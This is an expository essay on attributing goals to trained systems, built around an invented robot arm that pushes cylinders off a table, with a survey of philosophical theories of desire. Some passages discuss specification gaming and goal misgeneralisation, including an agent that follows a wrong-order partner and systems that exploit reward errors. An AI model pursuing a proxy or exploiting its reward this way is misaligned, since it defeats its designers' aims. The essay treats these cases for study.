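# Inferring a system's goals from unintended behaviour: the robot that pushes cylinders off a table

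## The cylinder-pushing robot and five explanations of what it does

Goal attribution is the practice of explaining what a person, an animal or a machine does by naming an outcome that it acts to bring about. People do this with one another all the time, but it is harder with machines whose behaviour nobody wrote out in advance. Engineers now produce many robots, and nearly all language models, by training, in which a program adjusts the system over many trials towards a higher score. The resulting system may do things that the engineers never intended, so an observer cannot rely on their intentions to identify its goals.

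Philosophers posed the general problem in the 1970s and called it radical interpretation. David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes and desires. Donald Davidson's interpreter knows only the person's behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets the same task for AI systems, where the starting facts include a network's structure, inputs, outputs and history.

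A system's behaviour is what it does, including what it would do in situations that have not come up. Its policy is the rule behind that behaviour, which assigns to each situation an action or a probability for each available action. A belief, loosely, is the system's model of how things are and what will happen if it acts. A goal is an outcome that the behaviour is organised to bring about, so the behaviour changes when reaching that outcome requires different actions. A blender has no goal in this sense, but the essay *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* remarks that people might start to talk as though it had one if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Chalmers pairs an AI system's goals with desires and its models of the world with beliefs, though he adds that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal, and few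 people would credit a thermostat with a mind. Whether having a goal is enough for having a desire depends on the theory of desire.

### The case

The following example and its figures are invented. Designers want a robot arm to push small wooden objects across a table into a tray near the edge. They train the arm, then test it on 100 cylinders and 100 cubes. Eighty cylinders end up on the floor, but only five cubes do. Most of the other objects end up in the tray, and a few stay on the table.

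During training, a camera above the table supplied the score. The designers had masked the tray out of the picture, and the score rose as the rest of the table top emptied. They assumed that any object that left the table would be in the tray.

Robotics researchers have studied similar tasks. Ewerton, Villamizar and colleagues (2023) trained a network to push objects into a box that can be anywhere around a table. The network uses the box's position and a depth image, which records the distance to each visible point, to predict where and in which direction to push. Holodeck's *CleanUp-TableAndroid*, a simulated task, rewards an android based on how many pieces of trash it pushes off a table into an adjacent can. That reward depends on what reaches the can, whereas the camera in the invented example registers only what has left the table.

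The difference between 80% and 5% is far too large to be chance, so the robot's policy either treats the two kinds of object differently or treats them the same way with different results. Further trials on the same table would do little more than make these percentages more precise, because every explanation below already fits them.

### Five explanations

An observer who says the robot wants the cylinders on the floor is proposing a hypothesis. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which presents a method for explaining opaque agents, treats desires as a human observer's guesses about expected behaviour, which need to be verified. When such a guess holds up, the desire often comes from a rule in the system, the design of the reward or a statistical bias in the training data.

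The most literal guess is that the robot's goal is to get cylinders onto the floor (the *floor goal*). If so, it handles cubes as the designers hoped, but when it handles cylinders the tray is only an obstacle, and the twenty cylinders that did not fall are failures.

Under the *mistaken tray goal*, the eighty falls are the failures. The robot aims at the tray for both shapes, but it expects a cylinder to slide and stop as a cube does, so it pushes too hard and the cylinder rolls across the tray and over the edge. Chalmers gives a rough version of a classic principle that a system desires an outcome when it acts in a way that will bring the outcome about if its beliefs are true. These pushes fit the principle because they would put the cylinders in the tray if cylinders didn't roll.

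The *clear-table goal* is an empty table, which is what the camera-based reward favoured. Under this goal, it doesn't matter whether an object ends up in the tray or on the floor. One firm push clears either shape from the table, and it just happens that a cube stops in the tray while a cylinder rolls on. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes the general pattern. Learning brings a system's motivations closer to the reward function until they match it too closely and the system exploits the function's errors.

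The robot's goal may have nothing to do with the cylinders. Suppose they usually stand in the row nearest the edge, with the cubes behind them, and the arm brushes them off the table while reaching for a cube. The falls are then a *side effect*. They are regular and even predictable, but the robot does not act in order to cause them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives the example of a robot surgeon that operates to save a patient, who dies from the surgery.

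In the last explanation, the *fixed response*, the robot isn't pursuing any outcome. A curved outline in the camera image triggers a push, always of the same length and in the same direction. This explanation is modelled on the robot in Yvain's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, which rolls forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser at any region whose blue value passes a threshold. An observer would think its goal was to destroy blue objects. But in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, it fires at the hologram on every visit, without effect, and ignores the projector, even though destroying the projector would remove the blue. Yvain concludes that the robot never minimised anything and only executes its program.

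In a comment under the essay, Wei Dai describes a second robot that behaves the same way for a different reason. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers a world with fewer blue cells. Yvain's robot corresponds to the fixed response, while Wei Dai's has a goal and a false picture of the world, like the robot with the mistaken tray goal.

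### The designers' aim, the training reward and the learned goal

"The robot's goal" can mean the designers' aim, which was to get objects into the tray; the training reward, which was based on the camera's score for an empty table; or the learned goal, which is what the trained robot now pursues, if it pursues anything.

They differ because of how training works. The robot tries a push, the camera returns a number, and a learning algorithm uses that number to adjust the policy so that high-scoring pushes become more likely. The robot doesn't receive the number as an instruction. After training, the designers can unplug the camera and the robot will keep pushing as before.

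A reward can miss the designers' aim, as the camera's does. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) uses the established term *specification gaming* for behaviour that exploits a poor choice of reward. The paper is mainly about *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong thing, and this can happen even when the reward was right. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a set order and trained alongside an expert that did so correctly. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner because it had learned to follow, even though it could observe the negative reward it was accumulating. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that training a model on an objective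 does not guarantee that it will pursue that objective rather than some proxy for it.

The same thing can happen on the table. With the mistaken tray goal, the robot has learned the designers' aim, although the camera didn't check for exactly that. The clear-table goal matches the reward but not the designers' aim. The floor goal matches neither, because the robot came to favour putting cylinders on the floor when any other way of removing them would also have scored. If the falls are a side effect, the learned goal concerns the cubes, and if the pushing is a fixed response, the robot has no learned goal for cylinders.

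Distinguishing a faulty reward from a misgeneralised goal requires knowing what reward the training process would have given in situations that never arose. This is easy here because the designers can place a cylinder on a chair and read the camera's number. According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, it will probably get harder as systems grow more complicated, because both the actual and the hypothetical rewards become difficult to assess.

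Whether the robot counts as broken also depends on the standard used to judge it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) observes that an artefact can malfunction relative to its makers' intention while still working according to its actual structure. A robot with the clear-table goal that drops eighty cylinders has done well by the only measure used in its training. Some roboticists build the distinction between the makers' intention and the robot's own goals into their designs. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) assigns purposes to the designer or user and desires to the robot, and treats matching the two as a separate problem.

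### Different repairs

Which explanation is correct matters to the designers because they have to decide what to change, even though the cylinders end up on the floor in every case.

If the robot has the tray goal but is mistaken about how cylinders roll, it needs to learn how they roll, and its goal can stay the same. The same lesson would do harm if the robot has the floor goal, because it would help the robot push the last twenty cylinders over the edge.

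If the robot's goal is to clear the table, the designers need to write a new score that counts objects in the tray, then train the robot further. Deducting points for every fall would not be enough, because the robot could still empty the table by pushing cylinders onto a chair. If its goal is to get cylinders onto the floor, it also needs retraining, but a better score may not be enough. The old score gave no more points for the floor than for other ways of clearing the table, yet the robot came to prefer the floor, so the designers have less reason to trust that it will learn to pursue exactly what the new score rewards. They would also need to vary the training scenes, with trays at different heights and edges with and without a rim, so that the robot can't get a full score by pursuing some other goal that happens to put objects in the tray.

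If the falls are a side effect, the designers can leave more room between the rows or plan a path for the arm that goes around the cylinders. If a fixed response causes them, the designers have to change the rule behind it, and more knowledge will not help the robot unless it changes that rule. Yvain's robot keeps firing at a hologram even after he gives it human-level intelligence in a side module and teaches it exactly how the hologram projector works.

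A rim around the table would stop most of the falls under any of the five explanations, and a busy workshop might well settle for that. But the designers still wouldn't know which explanation was right, so they would have to guess how the robot would behave at another table.

### Different behaviour in a new room

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes goals and actions as two views of one thing. In a given environment, an agent's goals determine its best actions, except when several are equally good, and we can infer its goals from its actions. This assumes that the agent acts optimally, which a robot with a false belief about whether cylinders roll does not. It also considers only one environment, where different goals may lead the robot to make the same push.

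Attributing a goal to a system is useful mainly because it helps predict what the system will do in environments where it hasn't been observed. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its moves in a stored table. Only the searching program looks as if it was trying to win, because it still plays perfectly when the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, while the other program then loses to almost anyone.

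Suppose the designers make a similar change for the robot by setting up a new room. Felt covers the table, so a cylinder stops as soon as the arm stops pushing it. One cylinder stands on the felt, and there are no cubes in the room. A side table of the same height adjoins the main table close to the cylinder. The tray is further away, and beyond it is an open edge. A ring is painted on the felt. Assume that the robot can see the layout and that any goal it has concerns only the main table.

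| Explanation | What happens in the new room |
|---|---|
| Floor goal | The robot pushes the cylinder past the tray and over the open edge |
| Mistaken tray goal | The cylinder ends in the tray, because on felt the robot's expectation is correct |
| Clear-table goal | The cylinder ends on the side table, the nearest place that leaves the main table empty |
| Side effect | The cylinder stays where it is, because there is nothing behind it to reach for |
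| Fixed response | The cylinder stops after one push of the usual length, and the robot pushes at the painted ring as well |

These predictions hold only if the robot is able to do what its goal would require. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. Their example is a stone that craves cheese, which behaves the same with or without the craving because it cannot move. Similarly, a robot whose arm is too weak to drag a cylinder across felt would leave it standing, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the earlier falls were a side effect. Even if the robot is able, observing it in one room is seldom enough. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that telling one mental state from another in language models may require observation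 across many settings with different practical stakes and different evidence.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a further difficulty, which may remain however many rooms the robot is tested in. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and they see no general way to choose between a goal and a slightly more detailed version of it. Likewise, the robot's goal could be cylinders on the floor, cylinders anywhere lower than the table, or the noise they make on landing. From this and several other problems, they conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. They may be right about fine distinctions, but their conclusion is less convincing for coarse ones, because a cylinder in the tray and a cylinder on the floor are in different places however finely we describe the goal.

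## What it means to say that a system desires something

Suppose the designers run the test in the felt-covered room, and the robot pushes the cylinder past the tray and over the open edge. They try other tables, trays and edges, and the cylinder keeps ending up on the floor. That would be good evidence that the robot's goal is to get the cylinder onto the floor. It would not yet show that the robot *wants* the cylinder there, because philosophers disagree about whether a desire requires more than a goal, and if so, what.

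They disagree partly because several things happen at once when a person wants something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, feels an urge for one until she gets it, enjoys the thought of it, finds her mind returning to it and judges that tea would be good. The robot with the floor goal resembles Nora in acting to get an outcome, but it may have no feelings and make no judgements about what is good. Whether the robot has a desire depends on which of Nora's tendencies are essential to desire and which only accompany it.

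### Acting on one's beliefs

The most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. In its simplest form, a creature desires an outcome if it is disposed to act in ways that bring that outcome about. This definition counts tics as desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, so by this definition she wants to stutter. The robot with the fixed response would likewise want cylinders on the floor, merely because its push usually sends them there.

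Dispositional theorists avoid this result by adding beliefs to the condition. In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss quote Robert Stalnaker's formula, according to which to desire an outcome is to be disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This is a dispositional form of the principle that Chalmers uses. Someone who wants a mango goes to the fridge if she believes there is one inside, and to the shop if she believes the fridge is empty. She may do neither if she is asleep or wants something else more. The trips have in common only that she expects each to get her a mango. A stutter doesn't vary in this way with the speaker's beliefs about what would produce one.

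Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, distinguishes belief from desire by how each responds to perception. Someone who believes that a cylinder is on the floor tends to lose that belief on seeing it on the table. Someone who wants the cylinder to be on the floor tends to keep that desire after seeing it on the table, and the desire disposes them to move it. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. Roughly, a belief should match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith holds that a desire's functional role (the causes and effects that make it the kind of state it is) consists of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs.

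The best argument for this theory is that it fits how we use desires to explain actions. A desire for a mango explains why someone goes to the shop if they believe the shop sells mangoes, or to the fridge if they believe there is one inside. The theory also allows a desire to last while its owner feels nothing, as most of our desires do for most of the day. An observer can therefore ask what a machine wants without first finding out whether it feels anything.

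Dennis Stampe's tennis player is a difficulty for the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and his nerves then dispose him to serve that way, although he doesn't want to double fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau reply that a desire is a state whose function is to produce the actions that satisfy it, and causing a double fault is not the function of the player's belief. For a trained robot, the function of a state would presumably depend on its training. A simpler reply is to read "whatever" strictly. A man who wanted to double fault would be ready to do it by any convenient means, such as hitting the ball into the stands, and the nervous player is not.

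On this theory, the robot with the floor goal wants cylinders on the floor, provided its model of the world counts as a set of beliefs. It gives longer pushes on felt because a cylinder on felt needs a longer push to go over the edge. The robot with the fixed response has no such desire, since nothing it could learn about felt would change its push.

### Why a desire and its object cannot be settled separately

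An engineer hoping to find the robot's desire inside its network might first look for an internal state that drives action and conclude that it is a desire. She might then work out what the desire is for by checking which events in the world activate that state. Several philosophers of mind have divided the problem in the same way. They hold that a state's functional role determines its *attitude type* (whether it is a belief, a desire or something else), while its *content* (what it is about) comes from another source, such as its causal links to objects or its evolutionary purpose.

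Schwarz, in *Mental content and functional role* (2024), argues that a state's functional role constrains its content as well as its attitude type, such as belief or desire. His example is a desire for coffee, whose role is roughly to cause behaviour that the subject believes will get them coffee. Most other desires have a different role, so the role already depends on the content. Now suppose that causal links gave a state with this role the content that horses can fly. It would not be a desire that horses can fly, since it doesn't move anyone to do anything about horses. It would not be a belief that they can, for similar reasons. Nor would it be a desire for coffee, because its content has nothing to do with coffee. Schwarz concludes that no such state exists, and the only explanation he can think of is that role constrains content.

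The engineer's second step can therefore go wrong. Suppose she finds a unit in the network that controls the pushes and becomes active whenever a cylinder hits the floor. She cannot tell what the unit is a desire for until she knows what it does. If the pushes bring cylinders into the tray whenever the robot has an accurate model of how they move, the unit is not a desire for cylinders on the floor, even though every fall activates it.

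Schwarz is partly answering Stalnaker, whose example is Mary, who plays the cello at three in the morning to annoy her neighbour Fred. On an imaginary planet exactly like ours, Mary's double has the same dispositions, but she wants to annoy Fred's double. Dispositions alone therefore don't determine which man the desire is about. Stalnaker goes further and claims that they entail nothing about the content of beliefs and desires. Schwarz thinks this is obviously false, since most combinations of beliefs and desires, including his own, would make no sense of Mary's playing.

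A system's dispositions rule out most combinations of beliefs and desires, but many remain. According to Schwarz, David Lewis concluded that dispositions leave the content of beliefs and desires badly underdetermined if we assume only that agents tend to do what would satisfy their desires given their beliefs. The robot that pushes a cylinder over the open edge would do the same if it wanted the cylinder in the tray and believed that the floor was the tray. With strange enough beliefs, it could want almost anything and still behave this way. Lewis's assumption alone gives no grounds for rejecting the tray interpretation, although nobody would take it seriously.

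### Charity and the intentional stance

Interpretationists hold that to have a desire is to be best interpreted as having it, and that the best interpretation is the one that makes most sense of the agent. Philosophers call this requirement the *principle of charity* (Siantonas, 2023, *Knowledge and Content*). Lewis and Davidson both relied on some version of it for their radical interpreters, although they disagreed about what a desire is. Lewis thought it was an internal state that plays enough of the causal roles we associate with desire, while Davidson thought it was a state of the whole creature. The principle counts against interpreting a robot with a working camera as believing that the floor is a tray, unless something explains how it came to believe this.

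Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to make sense of an agent, and their answers can lead to different conclusions about the robot. If charity means attributing as many true beliefs as possible, the floor goal has an advantage over the mistaken tray goal, because it lets us credit the robot with a true belief about how cylinders roll. Siantonas argues that believing well is different from believing truly, and that we should interpret agents as having the best dispositions to acquire knowledge. Williams (2021) holds in *Reply to Critics* that the correct interpretation is the one on which the agent is most responsive to reasons.

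Suppose the robot had handled only cubes before the test. It could then reasonably expect a cylinder to slide like a cube, and an interpreter who looks for good reasoning could still conclude that the robot wants the cylinder in the tray and is mistaken about how it will move. If the robot had already watched a thousand cylinders roll off the table, that mistake would be hard to justify, and it would be more charitable to conclude that the robot wants the cylinder on the floor. So the same pushes can call for different interpretations, depending on what the robot has been able to learn.

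Daniel Dennett turned interpretation into a method of prediction, which he called the *intentional stance*. His other two methods are to predict a system from its physical make-up or to assume that it will work as designed. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers its goals according to those beliefs. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, applies this to a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on as it turns towards the kitchen. An observer can explain the turn by supposing that the robot believes its battery is low and the docking station is in the kitchen, and that it wants to recharge. If she remembers leaving a bin in front of the station, she will move it out of the robot's way.

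Predictions like this are the main argument for interpretationism, because they often succeed when the observer knows nothing about the machine's internal workings. Dennett thinks such success is all there is to having beliefs and desires. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that summarises his chapter "True Believers", he holds that a system really has a belief if that belief is part of the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour, and he treats desires the same way.

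The method is less definite when a system doesn't behave as the observer expects. An observer who starts from the arm's purpose will assume that it wants objects in the tray. After eighty falls, she has to revise either the desire she attributed to the robot or her estimate of its competence. Datteri points out that Dennett declined to define rationality, and that without further detail the stance doesn't yield precise predictions. He also argues that people can attribute desires to a robot without expecting it to act rationally on them.

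Critics object that interpretationism makes desires depend on the observer. Dennett himself imagines Martians who can predict human society particle by particle, without treating anyone as having beliefs. We would be as simple to them as thermostats are to us, so we would seem to have desires relative to one another but none relative to the Martians. Similarly, an engineer who could calculate every movement of the arm from the network's weights would not need to assume that the robot has the goal of getting cylinders onto the floor, but a visitor to the workshop would find that assumption helpful. It would be odd if the robot had a desire because of the visitor's ignorance.

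Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he argues that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone finds that description. The short description "it gets cylinders to the floor" covers long pushes on felt, short ones on wood and detours around a tray. The engineer could calculate each of these and still fail to notice that they all have the same result. This seems a good answer to the charge, because the pattern exists even if an observer ignores it.

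Dennett accepts some indeterminacy. In the same paper he allows that two interpreters may find different patterns in the same behaviour and disagree about which parts are noise, with no deeper fact to show who is right. Interpreters could disagree in this way about the test on the original table, with one attributing the floor goal to the robot and the other the mistaken tray goal. But a test in a new room can distinguish the two goals, so the indeterminacy here may only reflect how little the observers have seen.

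A harder case for interpretationists is a machine that works from an enormous stored table listing a suitable response to every situation it could meet. If only behaviour matters, it has the same desires as a machine that behaves the same way by working out what to do. Williams considers a creature that runs on such a table but has the conscious experiences and behaviour of a human being. He thinks it would be "as dumb as a toaster" and would lack a human being's rich beliefs and desires, so correct interpretation must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour. A strict behavioural interpretationist has to conclude that the creature does have those beliefs and desires. The case is hypothetical, since no real workshop could store a table that covered every possible room.

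Either kind of interpretationist can say that a robot with the floor goal wants the cylinders on the floor, as long as it isn't running on a lookup table. If the robot has only the fixed response, a one-line rule about curved outlines predicts every push, including the push at the painted ring, so attributing a desire to it would add nothing to the prediction. Dennett is willing to credit an ordinary thermostat with half a dozen beliefs and desires, and he sees no sharp line between it and us. But a thermostat at least turns the heating off once the room is warm, while the robot with the fixed response does the same thing wherever the cylinders end up.

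### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn (1993) described a man who is very similar to the robot with the floor goal. Whenever he sees that a radio is off, he tries to turn it on, but not in order to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss add that he acts intentionally rather than by reflex. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, but he will stay out if he believes they are wired to explosives. He therefore meets Stalnaker's condition for wanting the radios on.

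Quinn could not see how this strange state gave the man even a weak reason to turn on a radio. He thought the man would have a reason only if he also thought that his action led to something good or away from something bad. Quinn said he wasn't sure whether the state was a desire.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains a similar case. Someone says he wants a saucer of mud, and when asked what for, he replies that it isn't for anything, he just wants it. His listeners will try to find out what seems desirable to him about it, such as whether the mud is a symbol of something or he likes the feel of it. If he rejects every suggestion, it becomes hard to understand what he means by saying that he wants it. The robot couldn't say what seems desirable about pushing cylinders off the table either.

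Some evaluative theorists hold that to desire an outcome is to believe that it is good. Others, including Stampe and Graham Oddie, hold that the outcome must *appear* good, in roughly the way that a stranger may look like someone famous. Stampe argues that a person can consistently say "this is good, but it doesn't seem good to me", but can't consistently say "I want this, but it doesn't seem good to me".

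Lewis found a formal problem for the version that identifies desires with beliefs. Suppose a rational woman wants a radio to be on exactly as strongly as she believes that it would be good for the radio to be on. Decision theory measures how desirable it is for the radio to be on by considering how things would be if it were on, so learning that it is on should not change how desirable that is. On the belief theory, learning this should therefore not change her confidence that it would be good for the radio to be on.

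An invented example shows why this cannot always hold. Suppose she starts with a confidence of 1/2 in *A* and 1/2 in *G*, and treats the two as independent. She then learns only that at least one of them is true. This rules out one of four equally likely possibilities. *G* is true in two of the remaining three, so her confidence in *G* rises to 2/3. If she then learns that *A* is true, her confidence in *G* falls back to 1/2. The desirability of *A* should not have changed, but the belief theory implies that it has.

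Several philosophers have responded by reformulating the belief theory within decision theory. Stampe and Oddie avoid the problem because they hold that an appearance of goodness is not a belief. Both versions have trouble accounting for animals' desires. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but they probably lack a concept of goodness and perhaps can't perceive anything as good either. If rats can have desires without representing anything as good, it is unclear why people couldn't.

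Smithies and Weiss explain animals' desires in terms of feelings. They call a desire *basic* if it isn't based on the creature's other desires or beliefs. In their view, a basic desire is a feeling of attraction to an outcome or aversion to its absence, or a disposition to have such feelings. A hungry animal can feel attracted to food without having any concept of the good. Other desires depend on basic ones. Someone who takes cod liver oil for her joint pain need not feel attracted to the oil, because her desire for it depends on her aversion to the pain.

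Smithies and Weiss start from the premise that every basic desire gives its owner a reason to act and needs no further reason to support it. They argue that a bare disposition to act, such as the radio man's, gives no reason, and that a belief that something is good gives one only if the belief itself rests on reasons. They infer that basic desires must be feelings or dispositions to have feelings, and conclude that the radio man has no desire to turn on radios, however reliably he does it.

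A dispositional theorist can say that the man does have a desire, but a pointless one. Smithies and Weiss reply that giving people reasons is as much a part of our ordinary concept of desire as moving them to act. They report that Smith himself conceded in 2011 that the radio man lacks any liking for the world as he is disposed to make it. Smithies and Weiss agree that a feeling is missing but think it is attraction rather than liking, since a person can be drawn to retirement and then find it boring. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers similarly distinguishes desires that involve feelings from goal states, which he thinks many philosophers confuse with them.

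On an evaluative theory, neither version of the robot wants the cylinders on the floor unless that outcome seems good or attractive to it. Many trained systems calculate a *value* for each situation, an estimate of how much reward will follow, and choose actions that lead to high values. If a high value moves the robot's arm, that shows only that the robot is motivated, as the radio man is. An evaluative theorist would need a further reason to think that the high value makes a fallen cylinder look good to the robot.

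### Desire as a source of learning

Training a robot with rewards seems closer to Schroeder's (2004) account of desire. In *Three Faces of Desire*, he links desire to motivation, pleasure and reward, and takes reward to be the essential one. On his theory, to desire an outcome is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. When Nora registers that she has tea, a signal in her brain strengthens whatever dispositions led to it. Her trip to the kettle and her enjoyment of the tea are normal effects of the desire, not the desire itself. Arpaly and Schroeder defended the same view in *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

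Tan's *Can machines have desires?* sets out the evidence for this theory and applies it to machines. In one experiment, hospitalised heroin users could earn further doses of a drug by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did this for as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine, which they rated as worthless and which gave them no pleasure, but not for salt water. In another, researchers made rats eat by electrically stimulating their brains. The rats worked to get the food but showed none of the facial movements that normally indicate that a rat likes its food.

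These results separate wanting from pleasure but not from action, since the patients pressed the lever and the rats ate. Tan uses Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers to separate wanting from action. These creatures cannot move, but they feel hope on sunny days and despair on cloudy ones. They still have feelings, though, and Strawson himself used them to support a theory based on pleasure. So none of these cases shows a learning signal that amounts to a desire when there is neither action nor feeling.

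The better argument for the theory compares desire with natural kinds such as water. People recognised water by its look and taste long before chemists discovered what it was. Schroeder argues that neuroscientists have similarly found that one structure, the system that releases dopamine, causes action, pleasure and some of the effects of desire on attention. Tan describes an experiment in which researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated this system. The rats' brains reorganised to process that tone better, but not when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors. Neither Schroeder nor Tan concludes that only creatures with dopamine can have desires, because the learning is what matters, whatever produces it.

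The theory has the strange consequence, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding the clouds or tending to do anything about the weather, as long as it represented sunshine and learned from it in the right way. Schroeder's defenders have to reply that discovering what a thing is may overturn what people assumed about it. This reply is more convincing for water than for desire, because acting and feeling are much closer to what people mean by "desire" than any look or taste is to what they mean by "water".

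Tan argues that *actor-critic* learning, a common kind of reinforcement learning, meets the condition. One part of the system, the actor, chooses actions, and another part, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. When the result is better or worse than predicted, the difference serves as a learning signal that adjusts both parts. Tan concludes that such a system treats certain outcomes as rewards and can therefore plausibly have desires, even if it has no feelings and no body.

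If we count the arm, the camera and the learning algorithm as one system, a reward-based theorist could say at most that this system wanted the table empty, because its learning signal tracked an empty table and not cylinders on the floor. That would be true even if the policy it produced aims to get the cylinders onto the floor. A reward-based theorist would therefore examine the training reward, whereas proponents of the other theories would examine the learned goal.

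B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which Tan also discusses, show how a reward can strengthen behaviour that nobody would say the reward was for. Skinner fed the birds at regular intervals whatever they did. One began to walk in circles and another kept thrusting its head into a corner, because each had happened to be doing this when food arrived. On the reward-based theory, the circling pigeon wanted food, though an observer who saw only the circling might think it wanted to go round in circles.

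Once the designers unplug the camera, the robot stops learning, so it no longer meets Schroeder's condition for any outcome. A sleeping person also learns nothing from rewards and still has desires, but she will learn from rewards again when she wakes up, whereas the robot will not unless someone restarts its training. If the robot kept learning, and each sight of a cylinder on the floor strengthened the pushes that had led to it, then on this theory the robot would want the cylinders on the floor, even if its pushes were as rigid between lessons as the fixed response.

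### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that the robot has finished training and does not run on a giant stored table.

| Theory | Robot with the floor goal | Robot with the fixed response |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Wants the cylinders on the floor, because it does what it expects will get them there | No desire, because its push doesn't depend on any belief about the result |
| Interpretationist | Wants them on the floor, because this makes most sense of its behaviour | No desire, because a one-line rule predicts its behaviour better |
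| Evaluative | No desire, unless a cylinder on the floor seems good or attractive to it | No desire, with the same exception |
| Reward-based | No desire, unless it resumes learning and learns from seeing cylinders on the floor | No desire, with the same exception |

People who accept the same theory of desire may still disagree about whether the robot's pushes adapt to the outcome, whether it is still learning, or whether it feels anything. The designers can investigate the first question by changing the room and the second by checking whether the network's weights still change. Feelings are much harder to investigate, because behaviour might be the same without them. The radio man might behave exactly like someone who loves turning on radios, so no number of pushes would show whether the robot feels drawn to the outcome.

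Suppose everyone agrees that the robot has the floor goal, feels nothing and has stopped learning. Smith and Schroeder would then expect the same push from it in every room and disagree only about the word "desire", since the state behind the push meets Smith's condition for a desire but not Schroeder's. Philosophers have a broader term, Davidson's *pro-attitude*, which covers hopes and wishes as well as desires. According to the MIT notes, Smith was content to restate his theory with that term when critics objected that hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires. Designers deciding how to repair the arm could also use the broader term, since the repair depends on whether the robot has the floor goal or the fixed response, not on which of its states are called desires.

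## Telling a goal from a fixed response

To tell the floor goal from a fixed response, the designers have to change something and see whether the pushes change too. Engineers and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what to change and which responses show that a machine has a goal.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering describes how this work led to a short essay that became central to cybernetics, a new field concerned with complex systems. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow try to define purpose using only what a thing does to its surroundings and how its surroundings affect it.

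"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation to another object or event. A clock doesn't meet this definition, because its hands aren't moving towards any final position, even though its maker had a purpose. A gun can serve its owner's purpose, but it doesn't meet the definition either, because nothing in the way it works keeps it on a target. A target-seeking torpedo does meet it, because seeking the target is part of how the torpedo works.

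Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "can interpret" is vague, so they make the idea more precise with *negative feedback*. The machine uses signals from the goal to measure how far off it is and to hold back movements that would otherwise go too far. The signals need not continue throughout the movement. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after starting could correct the strike, but the strike is still purposeful.

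If the robot's camera follows the cylinder during each push, and the arm keeps pushing when felt slows the cylinder, the robot is using feedback. The fixed response uses none, because the push is the same length whatever the cylinder does. But a robot could also examine the felt, calculate a longer push and carry it out with the camera off. Like the snake, it would have a goal without correcting its movement along the way. The designers therefore need to compare pushes on different surfaces as well as watch for corrections within one push.

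The definition leaves out the designers' aim. According to Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), Rosenblueth and Wiener later pointed out that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even if its designer didn't intend it to.

### Goals that are never reached

The philosopher Israel Scheffler, who first published his criticisms in 1959, objected that a purposeful system may never reach its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, and corrects so strongly that it overshoots further in the other direction. They compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water, until the water spills. These patients are trying to drink, but an observer who identifies goals by the past outcomes of similar behaviour could not identify that goal if the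 water had spilled every time.

If the observer doesn't require a movement to succeed, the same movement fits several goals. Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. It could be waiting for a mouse, but the crouch alone doesn't rule out that it's waiting for a bird. Knowing what the cat would do if something appeared doesn't settle its goal either. It would chase a mouse, but Scheffler pointed out that it would also go after a bowl of cream, although it isn't crouching there to get cream.

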